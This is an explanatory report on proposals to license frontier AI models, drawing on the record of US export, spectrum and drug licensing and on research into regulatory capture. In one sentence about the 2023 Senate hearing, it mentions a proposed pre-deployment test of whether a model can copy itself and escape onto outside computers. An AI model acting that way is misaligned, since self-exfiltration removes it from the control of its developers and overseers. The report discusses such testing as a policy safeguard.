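# Discretionary licensing of frontier AI and the record of export, spectrum and drug licensing

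## What is discretionary licensing, and why has it been proposed for AI?

Under discretionary licensing, the law bans an activity and an official can lift the ban for individual applicants after judging each case. Governments regulate the export of sensitive technology, the use of radio spectrum and the sale of new medicines this way. Since 2023, researchers, senators and some AI companies have proposed similar licensing for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Decades of decisions under the three older regimes offer evidence of how officials might use such a power over AI.

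### A ban with individual exceptions

A licence allows a particular person or firm to do something that is otherwise illegal. A driving licence leaves the examiner little choice, because anyone who passes the test gets one. For a discretionary licence, the statute sets a broad standard, often a phrase like "the public interest", and an official decides what it means for each applicant and product, so no applicant is entitled to a licence. Two firms with similar applications may get different answers, and neither can predict the answer from the rules.

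In practice, the line between the two kinds of licence is blurred, and a licence is more discretionary when the decision depends more on judgment. Drug reviewers, for example, look at trial statistics, which is similar to applying a fixed test, and then weigh benefits against side effects, for which there is no formula.

People often call several other tools licensing, but they work differently. Registration requires a firm to tell the government what it is doing, but the firm can carry on without waiting for a reply. In an auction, the government also grants individual permissions, but price determines who gets them. Auditors check whether a firm that is already operating meets a standard. Under liability, the activity is lawful from the start, and a court makes the firm pay if someone is harmed. Legislators can combine these tools with a licence, for instance by requiring licence holders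 to undergo audits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its control list has more than 3,000 items, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs officials to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential at the expense of US security, or that would conflict with US foreign policy.

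The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters and other non-federal users of the radio spectrum in the United States. The Communications Act of 1934 requires it to consider whether granting a license would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

A drug maker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it may sell a new drug in the United States. Since 1938 the maker has had to show that the drug is safe, and since 1962 that it also works. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, the physician-scientist Javorsky retells this history as a model for AI.

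### The case for licensing frontier models

Most AI proposals follow the drug regime, in which the maker runs the tests and submits the results to the agency. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls this approval regulation, under which a company must demonstrate safety through extensive testing and threat analysis before it may market its product.

The main argument for discretionary licensing is that some of the harms could not be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, copies spread and cannot be recalled. Javorsky observes that there is no obvious way to recall bytes as a drug company can recall a bad batch. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gives the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023.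 Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. The white paper adds that its examples of spread are not necessarily typical and that some may be harmless.

Mark and Scher point out that governments tend to act after a catastrophe. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and passed the Dodd-Frank banking law after the financial crisis had pushed unemployment to 10%. They doubt that society would get a second chance with an AI system more capable than people, so they argue for acting beforehand.

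Thalidomide is the supporters' best example of what discretionary licensing can do. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, in her first month as an FDA reviewer, received an application for the drug, a sleeping pill already on sale in dozens of countries. She found the safety evidence inadequate and kept refusing approval despite dozens of visits from the American licensee. Reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe in 1961, and by the estimate Javorsky gives, the drug left at least 10,000 children with severe physical defects. No rule at the time required Kelsey to look for birth defects. The drug stayed off the American market because she was free to judge the evidence inadequate and could withstand the company's pressure.

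Developers also know far more about their models than officials do. They choose the training data, see test results first and employ many of the people who can interpret them. A licence puts the burden of proof on developers. Their knowledge is still limited, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Taken alone, developers' greater knowledge supports something milder than a ban, because a duty to report, with audits and whistleblower protection, would also get information to the government. The white paper recommends those measures as well.

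Another argument for licensing is that liability works poorly for very large harms. A court can order compensation only after the harm has happened, and it cannot collect more than the company has. That is enough for a faulty ladder, but if a model helped somebody start a pandemic, no developer could pay for the damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit would deter less than it should. Liability does have one advantage over a licence, because a court can deal with a danger that no reviewer foresaw.

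Licensing is therefore easiest to justify where harm would be both very large and permanent. Anderljung and colleagues similarly thought it was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate. They warned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. His first recommendation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, was an agency that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and a set of tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

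Altman thought that requiring a licence above a threshold of computing power would be easiest to apply, but that a capability threshold would be more accurate. He suggested the ability to help create novel biological agents as one such capability. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would not need a licence. Altman had later, more powerful systems in mind, and told senators that the models available at the time did not warrant a licensing agency.

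Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, also backed a licence at the hearing. Altman's tests come close to a fixed-test permit, under which a model that passes may be released. Marcus leaned towards full discretionary licensing like the FDA's, with the developer arguing that benefits outweigh harms and outside scientists deciding whether the argument is good enough. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a scheme that would cover so broad a technology, and asked whether the witnesses had something like the FCC in mind.

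Probably no one could have built Altman's version in 2023. That July, Anderljung and colleagues described the existing tests for dangerous capabilities as largely qualitative and bespoke. They listed objectivity, meaning little reliance on an evaluator's judgement, among the qualities the tests still needed. Without settled tests, an agency has to rely on its own judgement, so a licence introduced at that stage would have been discretionary even if its statute described it differently.

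The white paper warned that an agency without expertise would depend on the companies to understand the technology. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions are steered towards the interests of the firms it regulates. The paper added that even an expert agency could increase the power of incumbents. Its proposed remedies included subsidies to help smaller developers comply, a waiting period before former officials could work for the industry, and the rotation of staff between roles. Several contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which might well have been among the first companies to hold a licence.

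In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. It would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit capture. The senators proposed liability alongside licensing, so people harmed by a model could also sue. The framework set no standard for refusing an applicant who met the conditions, which left open whether the body would have to license every such applicant or could decide case by case.

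Congress enacted none of this, and the industry became less enthusiastic. Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025 and urged senators to keep doing what had worked. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from that of two years earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced a narrower bill that would require developers of advanced systems to submit them for testing before deployment or face penalties (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*).

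*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a power for the government to block the release of models it judged unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. This reverses the default under a licence, because a developer may release a model unless the government objects. The practical difference could be small if developers had to wait for the government's answer before every release, since the wait would work much like a ban.

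In June 2026, the United States began using export controls to require approval of individual AI models. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement on two of its models. The Institute for Law & AI had earlier concluded that export controls and other existing powers could provide part of a licensing regime, but that a comprehensive one would almost certainly need new legislation.

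### A licence to train and a licence to deploy

Officials could require a licence at more than one stage of a model's life. A licence to train, or to develop, covers the computation that produces the model, and a licence to deploy covers its release to users. Mark and Scher divide deployment into the release of weights and access through an API, which lets customers use a model while it stays on the developer's computers. The distinction matters because a developer can switch off an API after a mistake but cannot withdraw published weights.

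Deployment licensing resembles drug approval more closely than development licensing does, because the official can review the maker's tests of an existing product. Anderljung and colleagues thought that it might come too late, since a thief can take a model before its release, staff and contractors already use it during testing, and a company might keep it to itself and sell only what it produces. They suggested that a development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They conceded that approval at the development stage is less common in other industries, but found precedents in the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs and in the registration and inspection of people who hold certain dangerous pathogens. Mark and Scher add nuclear power, where a company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate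 it.

An official deciding whether to allow a training run has much less evidence, because there is no model yet to test. The decision would depend on a plan, the developer's security and forecasts of what the model will be able to do, so a licence to train would leave more to discretion than a licence to deploy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a gradual path in which developers would first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need a regulator's approval. Only the last step is a licence. Frontier training runs already require long planning, so a review could in principle take place during the preparations.

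Either licence could attach to the activity or to the company. A licence for the activity covers one training run or one release, and a refusal blocks that project. A licence for the company resembles a bank's, and the agency can put the firm out of business by revoking it. At the 2023 hearing, Graham saw this power as an incentive for good behaviour. The same power would also give officials much more leverage over everything else the company does.

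### Four yardsticks

Critics expect officials to misuse that leverage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an "FDA for AI" would probably bring regulatory capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty, and that it would punish companies out of political favour. Javorsky, who wants such an agency, concedes that drug regulators' fear of the fallout from a bad approval is partly to blame for a decline in research productivity. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly eightyfold. Javorsky adds that the expense of approval shuts out many small companies. Four measures help to test such claims against the older regimes: approval rate, transparency, outside influence and consistency.

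The approval rate is approvals as a share of applications, and it depends heavily on which applications are counted. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications, approves 60, denies 10 and returns 30 undecided. It approved 60% of the applications it received and 86% of those it decided. A high rate may mean the agency is lax, or that applicants with weak cases have learned not to apply.

Transparency is how much the public can see of who applied, what the agency decided and why. Outside influence includes regulatory capture by firms and political capture, in which elected or appointed leaders use a regulator's decisions to reward allies, punish opponents or extract concessions. Consistency means that similar cases get similar decisions, whichever official handles them and whichever party governs. It is probably the hardest of the four to measure, because outsiders need to see the files to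 know whether two cases were alike, and because circumstances change, so an export that BIS could safely allow one year may be dangerous the next.

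## Why might a licensing agency be captured, and how could one tell?

Economists and political scientists have described several ways firms could influence the agency that licenses them. Few of these involve bribery, and some require no bad faith. Such influence is hard to detect because an honest agency can make many of the same decisions as a captured one.

### How firms gain influence

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. His article became the standard statement of the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase.

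Stigler's argument starts from the fact that a few firms may share the gains from a rule while millions of people share the losses. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $10 a year and brings five firms $150 million each. Consumers lose $1 billion and the firms gain $750 million, so the country is worse off. But no consumer will spend a day studying the rule to save $10, while each firm can profitably spend millions to keep it. The firms can offer a political party money and help with campaigns, and few voters will punish the party over a policy they have never heard of. Five firms can also organise more easily than 100 million consumers, a point he took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

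Established firms have a reason to prefer licensing to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains for them. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies also fell steadily, even as the freight they carried grew greatly and more than 5,000 applications for new licences were arriving each year.

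Some of Stigler's evidence was strong. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to loads of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations. A truck that served only one station, and so did not compete with the railway, could carry 14,000 pounds. Across the country, states tended to allow heavier trucks where railways specialised in long hauls and so faced less competition from them. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more urban, but over half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and many of those had the opposite sign from the one he predicted.

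Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a formal model to explain why industries do not get everything they want from regulation. A favour to one group provokes opposition from others, and politicians have to use resources to quiet it. They therefore stop at the point where a further favour would lose them as much support as it gained. In this model, firms would get part of what they asked for, and less after an accident had caught the public's attention. The winners need not be the largest firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%.

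Firms also have information that the agency needs. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a Congress that relies on an agency for information about a firm. If the agency discovers something the firm would prefer to hide, such as a failed safety test, the firm has a reason to reward it for keeping quiet. In the model, an interest group has more power when it gains from Congress remaining ignorant. Congress can respond by reducing how much the firm gains from the agency's silence.

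The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, asked whether large firms would do better even if no firm had captured the regulator. He imagined an agency that guards its reputation for keeping dangerous products off the market, as the FDA does. The agency watches the harm that a product causes in trials. By time t, it has observed harm of

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the true danger of the product, z(t) is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of t, and σ is the strength of the noise. With a lot of noise, the agency needs longer to learn how dangerous the product is. Approvals are costly to reverse, so it waits until the benefit of approving exceeds both the likely damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

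In this model, large and early firms have an advantage even though they have no political power over the agency. The agency knows more about a firm that has applied many times and so decides its cases faster, even if the firm's safety record is worse than average. The first drug for a disease gets a quicker decision than later ones, even later ones that work better, because organised patients press the agency for a treatment. A large firm can also survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up.

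Stigler advised researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter's model is a serious problem for that advice, because a researcher who applied it to the model would find capture where there was none. Carpenter does not claim that capture is rare in practice, and he notes that firms with political influence could benefit from it in addition to the advantages they already have.

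Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that officials are also more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, participants offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. Kwak also notes that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, so the officials and the lobbyists were often similar people at different points in their careers.

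Cultural influence may be common, but researchers can rarely show that it changed a decision. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient explanations and that nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

### Why discretion makes lobbying more profitable

A fixed test limits what a firm can gain from influence. If everyone who passes gets a licence, a firm can lobby for an easier test, but its competitors would also benefit and may leave the lobbying to others. Under discretionary licensing, a firm can lobby for its own application and keep the whole gain. Officials also risk less by doing the favour, because under a standard like "the public interest" they can usually write a plausible justification for either decision.

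The expected return to lobbying is the value of the licence multiplied by how much lobbying raises the chance of getting it. Discretion mainly affects the second factor. A firm that is certain to pass or fail a fixed test cannot improve its chances by lobbying the examiner, but an official with discretion may find many cases close enough to decide either way.

In 1975 Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official, testified to the Senate about the Civil Aeronautics Board. He blamed the board's discretion and the way the board had used it, and said that regulatory agencies with broad discretion had generally exercised it in favour of the firms they were supposed to regulate. Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote his testimony in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*.

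*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar kind of decision. In 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and importers could apply to have individual products exempted. An exemption is not a licence, because a tariff does not ban an import, but officials decided the requests case by case under loose criteria, such as whether the tariff would do significant harm to American interests. They approved 1,022 of the 7,015 requests in the sample (14.6%).

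Firms that spent more on lobbying, relative to their size, were more likely to win approval. An increase of one standard deviation in this spending was associated with a 2.15 percentage point higher chance of approval, and an approval added about $51 million to the market value of the median firm. Together, these figures imply an expected gain of about $1.1 million per application if lobbying caused the whole difference. Merit also counted, since requests that met the official criteria were more likely to be approved.

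Fotak and colleagues found no link between political donations and approval in a separate Commerce Department programme that granted exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs. An inspector general oversaw that programme, whereas they describe the one for Chinese goods as lacking effective oversight. The two programmes covered different products and had different staff, so the comparison cannot establish that the inspector general's oversight caused the different results. The steel and aluminium finding does suggest that officials can decide case by case without favouring donors.

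### How safe is safe enough?

Influence can be subtle because the right decision is often uncertain. An agency can make two kinds of mistake: it can approve something harmful, at a cost of A, or refuse something harmless, at a cost of B. Let p be the probability that the product is harmful. Approval then has an expected cost of pA, and refusal an expected cost of (1 − p)B. The agency should approve when

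pA < (1 − p)B, or equivalently p < B/(A + B).

If approving a harmful product does society three times as much damage as refusing a safe one, the agency should approve any product whose probability of harm is below 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. An agency that weighs the two mistakes differently will have a different threshold.

| How the agency weighs mistakes | A:B | Approves if the probability of harm is below |
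|---|---|---|
| By their cost to society | 3:1 | 25% |
| Mostly by the blame it would get for a disaster | 19:1 | 5% |
| As the firms would | 1:1 | 50% |

An agency may become too cautious because the victims of a bad approval are easy to identify and will complain, while people who would have benefited from a refused product may never hear of it. Such an agency would turn down a product with a 15% probability of harm, even though society would be better off with it. Firms have the opposite bias because they bear the full loss from a refusal, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad approval. An agency that shared their view would approve a product with a 40% probability of harm.

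Outsiders cannot observe the threshold directly, and an agency can also favour firms without changing it. If the correct threshold is a 25% probability of harm, a product whose real probability is 40% should fail, but it will pass if reviewers rely on the applicant's data and estimate 20%. Everyone in the agency may sincerely believe they applied the right standard. The influence Kwak describes could work this way, as could the hiding of information in Laffont and Tirole's model.

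A captured agency may also be too strict. Carpenter and Moss distinguish the capture that worried Stigler, in which established firms use regulation to keep out competitors, from what they call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules that apply to them. An agency captured by established firms might accept a 50% probability of harm from those firms but only 5% from newcomers. Its overall approval rate could be high or low, depending on who applied.

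The formula leaves out a third option, waiting for more evidence. Suppose a product has a 20% probability of harm. Measured in units of B, a harmful approval loses 3 and a wrongful refusal loses 1. Approving now has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.8. If a further test would show for certain whether the product is harmful, the agency should wait as long as the combined loss from the test and the delay is less than 0.6. Real tests are imperfect, so waiting is worth less, but Carpenter's agency also delays approvals to gain evidence. A long review is therefore poor evidence that officials are hostile to an applicant.

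### What an approval rate can show

A hypothetical agency receives 1,000 applications in a year. It approves 850, denies 20 and returns 130 without a decision, which BIS calls "returned without action". It has approved 85% of all applications, or 98% of those it decided. A critic will cite 98% to show that the agency approves almost everything, while an official will cite 85% to show that it is careful.

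Which figure is more informative depends on what happened to the 130. If most of those applicants had forgotten a form and got a licence the following month, the agency was not really turning them away. If most gave up, the agency had in effect refused 15% of applications rather than 2%. An outsider cannot tell which happened from the rate alone and would have to follow individual applicants over time.

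A bigger problem is selection in who applies. Applications cost money, and a firm that expects a refusal may not apply. Suppose another 500 firms in the example wanted a licence but didn't apply because they knew the agency would turn them down. The agency would then have approved only 850 of the 1,500 firms that wanted a licence, or 57%, but its statistics would leave out the 500 that never applied.

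Changes in who applies can even make an agency look more lenient as it becomes stricter or clearer. Suppose the agency announces that it will refuse all exports to a certain country, and 100 firms that it would previously have denied or sent away stop applying. Applications fall from 1,000 to 900 while approvals stay at 850, so the approval rate rises from 85% to 94%, although no firm has found it easier to get a licence.

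A low approval rate also proves little about influence. In Fotak and colleagues' study, tariff officials refused about 85% of requests, yet politically connected firms still did better than others.

Approval rates still have some uses. If an agency approves 85% of applications, a critic cannot truthfully say that it blocks most applicants. If the rate changes suddenly while the number and type of applicants stay about the same, the agency has probably changed its policy, which is worth investigating. Researchers need evidence about particular decisions to find out whether firms or politicians caused the change.

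### What counts as proof of capture

By Carpenter and Moss's demanding standard, a regulator is captured only if the industry intentionally steers it towards the industry's own interests, and does so consistently or repeatedly. They say that a researcher who claims to have found capture should state what the public interest required, in a form that others could disprove. The researcher should also show that policy moved away from that interest towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately pressed for the change and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

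A researcher could use the approval threshold to meet the opening requirement. They could argue that a harmful approval does three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, defend that estimate, and then check whether the agency approved products with more than a 25% probability of harm. People who disagreed would at least know which number to dispute. In practice, reasonable people often differ about the public interest. Kwak's example is the federal regulator of national banks, which in 2003 proposed to exempt these banks from more state laws. It received over 2,700 comments and kept the core of the plan, although the vast majority of comments that were not form letters opposed it. Even so, Kwak thinks it is hard to prove that such deregulation was against the public interest as people could have understood it before the financial crisis.

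The requirement of intent excludes a lot of evidence that scholars used to accept. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly see things as the railways did. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss answer that it contains only a prediction, by an observer who may have had a stake in the matter, and no evidence about what the commission did. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American cases to meeting their standard, but even there they find proof of the industry's role hard to establish.

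In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter describe cases in which closer research weakened a claim of capture. Scholars had commonly blamed established broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to expand the broadcast band in 1927. Moss and a co-author found no evidence that the broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

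This standard probably misses some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss acknowledge. Firms seldom write down that they intend to harm the public, and influence of the kind Kwak describes may leave no record at all. Carpenter and Moss accept this risk because they think false accusations are the more common error. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) gives some support to that view. In data on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents, Yackee found that groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that industry had captured the process.

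Reliable evidence of capture was scarce for a long time. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the theory and the empirical research, with an emphasis on public utilities. The review covered officials who move to industry jobs, firms that lobby by supplying information, firms that threaten regulators, and how the method of choosing regulators affects their decisions. Dal Bó found little empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture. Moss and Carpenter later thought this was still broadly correct, though less so each year.

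A captured agency may still be worth keeping. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. Suppose a licensing regime had benefits of $100 million a year and costs of $40 million. If industry influence wasted $20 million of the benefits, the regime would still be worth having, although reform would improve it. If influence wasted more than $60 million, the public would be better off without the regime. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. Stigler's followers would dispute that, and the evidence is too thin for a general answer.

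### Better tests

Researchers can learn more from the outcomes of marginal approvals, the cases an agency only just accepted, than from the average outcome. Suppose an agency is meant to reject products with more than a 25% probability of harm, but it approves 800 with a 1% probability and 50 with a 50% probability. About 33 of the 850 would be harmful, or 4%, which looks like a good record because most of the applications were easy. Among the 50 doubtful products, about half would be harmful, twice what the threshold allows.

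The same test can reveal favouritism. If products that barely won approval prove harmful more often when they come from established firms than from newcomers, the agency probably set a lower bar for established firms or believed too much of what they told it. The test works best when there are many cases and the harm appears quickly. It works badly for rare disasters, since an agency may take large risks for years before anything goes wrong. It also reveals little about wrongful refusals, because nobody sees how a refused product would have performed.

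Another approach is to compare similar applications that had different results. In the tariff programme, several companies sometimes requested exemptions for products with the same customs code, and only some succeeded. Fotak and colleagues examined these inconsistent decisions separately and found that political connections still helped predict who won. Inconsistency alone would have been weaker evidence, because reviewers can disagree in good faith and a tariff may hurt one importer more than another. Researchers therefore need to show that the differences follow influence rather than chance or need.

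Decisions against staff advice can help reveal capture because the staff and the agency's leaders have seen the same file. If leaders repeatedly approve applications that reviewers wanted to refuse, mostly from firms with political connections, they should have to explain why. They may have good reasons, since they are entitled to consider matters a technical reviewer may not have weighed, such as foreign policy or a shortage of medicines. Political appointees can also have their own priorities. In research on mine safety that Moss and Carpenter summarise, such appointees affected enforcement beyond any industry influence. Agreement between leaders and staff does not prove independence, because reviewers who expect to be overruled may stop recommending refusals.

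Researchers can also check whether decisions change after a firm lobbies, but a change would not prove capture. A firm may choose to spend more on lobbying when it has a strong case and expects to win, and a lobbyist may succeed by giving officials accurate information they lacked. Fotak and colleagues reduced the first problem by using donations and lobbying from the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs. Their main results also held when they excluded certain states and industries that might have explained the pattern.

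Their findings on donations are harder to explain by firms supplying information. Under a Republican administration, a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's donations to Republicans was associated with a 3.94-percentage-point increase in its chance of approval. The same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a 3.40-point decrease. If donations only gave firms a chance to explain their case, donating to Democrats should have made little difference. An administration that rewarded its own party's donors and punished the other party's would explain both results.

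Punishing an opponent's donors is political capture. It would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, because it can happen without any regulated firm asking for it. An agency could therefore pass every test for industry influence and still treat firms unfairly. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues caution that their findings come from a single administration. Their data also do not record what firms requested or officials promised, so the evidence of favouritism is stronger than the evidence of any deal between firms and officials.

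## How often are export licences granted, and how consistently?

BIS approves most export licence applications. In the fiscal year ending September 2023, it approved 85% and denied 2%. Its approval rate for China was lower, about three-quarters over five years. For companies on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that exporters generally cannot supply without a licence, approval has depended heavily on who was president. Applying the same act of Congress, BIS granted hundreds of these licences a year under Joe Biden but only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025, under Donald Trump.

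### How BIS decides

BIS has nine calendar days for its initial review of an application. A licensing officer checks how BIS classifies the item, whether the stated use makes sense and whether the buyer may receive it. BIS can then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, made up of career officials from the same three departments and Commerce. A BIS employee chairs it and usually decides alone after hearing the others. Members vote only on cases involving certain jet-engine technology and commercial communications satellites, according to a critical review of BIS by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024). A department that objects to the chair's decision has five days to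 appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the President.

BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* requires the bureau to resolve every application, or refer it to the President, within 90 calendar days of registering it. A few kinds of delay don't count toward that limit, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question, so a review can lawfully take longer.

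Departments rarely escalate disputes over licence applications. In fiscal 2023, 614 cases, or 1.6% of the applications BIS processed, reached the Operating Committee, and 45 of those went on to the Advisory Committee.

### The approval record

According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS processed 37,943 applications that year. It approved 32,365, returned 4,998 without action and denied 580, or about 2%. Leaving out the returned applications raises the approval rate from 85% to 98%. In fiscal 2002, BIS also denied about 2% of applications (206 of 10,767) and returned 17%.

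The approval rate was higher for the military goods that BIS licenses, at 92% of 12,328 applications in fiscal 2023. Officials judge the buyer as well as the item, and the main destinations for these goods included Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, so the high approval rate may mean only that most applicants want to sell to allies. Most American exports need no licence. Goods shipped under a BIS licence were worth $8.5 billion that year, 0.4% of all US exports.

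BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* has much less detail. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, but its account of licensing gives no totals for approvals, returns or denials, so readers cannot work out an overall approval rate.

The table compares these totals with two smaller groups. The China figures come from a 2024 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats*, and the Entity List figures come from BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024).

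| Applications | Period | Number | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fiscal 2002 | 10,767 | 81% | 19% |
| All | Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 85% | 15% |
| All | Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | not given | not given |
| Exports to China | Fiscal 2018–2022 | 24,048 | 74% | 26% |
| Involving Chinese organisations on the Entity List | 2018–2023 | 3,934 | 67% | 33% |

### Exports to China

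Critics and defenders of BIS quote very different approval and denial rates for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority points out that BIS denied only 2% of applications in 2020 to export software and technology there, and approved nearly 90% of applications in 2021 for items on its control list. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, told the same committee that the government approved 69.9% of applications involving China in fiscal 2022 and denied or returned the other 30.1%. Shepardson also reported that another Commerce official put the share denied or returned in 2022 at about 26%. The two officials were probably counting different periods or types of application.

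Much of the gap comes from returned applications. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calculated that the approval rate for China applications in fiscal 2018 to 2022 was about 92% without the returned applications and 73% with them. Those rates imply that BIS denied roughly 6% of China applications and returned about 21%, compared with 13% returned for all destinations in fiscal 2023.

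BIS is supposed to return an application that has a serious deficiency BIS cannot correct. BIS acknowledged in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that its totals do not show how many returned applications exporters never refiled. The true refusal rate for China could therefore be anywhere between about 6% and 27%.

The sources conflict on whether approval is rarer for sensitive items. The committee's majority cites government statistics from August 2021 showing that officials approved more than 95% of requests to send China technology controlled for national security reasons. Under the regulations, the general policy was to approve such exports to civilian users. CSET, by contrast, wrote that BIS rarely approves licences for highly sensitive items of this kind. CSET gave no figure and noted that BIS does not release application data by sensitivity,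 so the majority's claim is better supported, at least for 2021.

### Licences for companies on the Entity List

Much of the political argument is about licences to export to Chinese companies on the Entity List. The House committee's majority highlights the first three months of 2022, when BIS approved more than $23 billion of these licences and denied only 8% of applications. BIS replied that it publishes its review policy for each listed company, so exporters mostly apply when they expect to succeed. It added that most of the applications were for low-technology goods or other items that raised no significant security concern.

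From 2018 to 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 67% of licence applications involving Chinese organisations on its trade restriction lists. The approved applications made up only 38% of the total value requested ($335 billion of $880 billion), so BIS was less likely to approve the largest requests. These values are exporters' estimates over a licence's usual four-year life, and many exporters never ship the full amount. An approval also does not always mean that the listed company received the goods, because exporters need a licence even when that company is only a middleman. Some approvals related to the telecoms company Huawei were for exercise equipment and office furniture.

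BIS then granted far fewer licences. According to its fiscal 2025 report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones, all for unusual situations such as closing down operations in countries under sanctions. The monthly average fell 96%, from about 44 to fewer than two.

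This comparison is imperfect because BIS does not give the number of applications for either period, and exporters who expected a refusal in 2025 may have stopped applying. Older licences can remain valid for years, so trade with these companies may have fallen by much less than 96%. A drop this large still suggests a change in policy, especially since BIS presents it as one.

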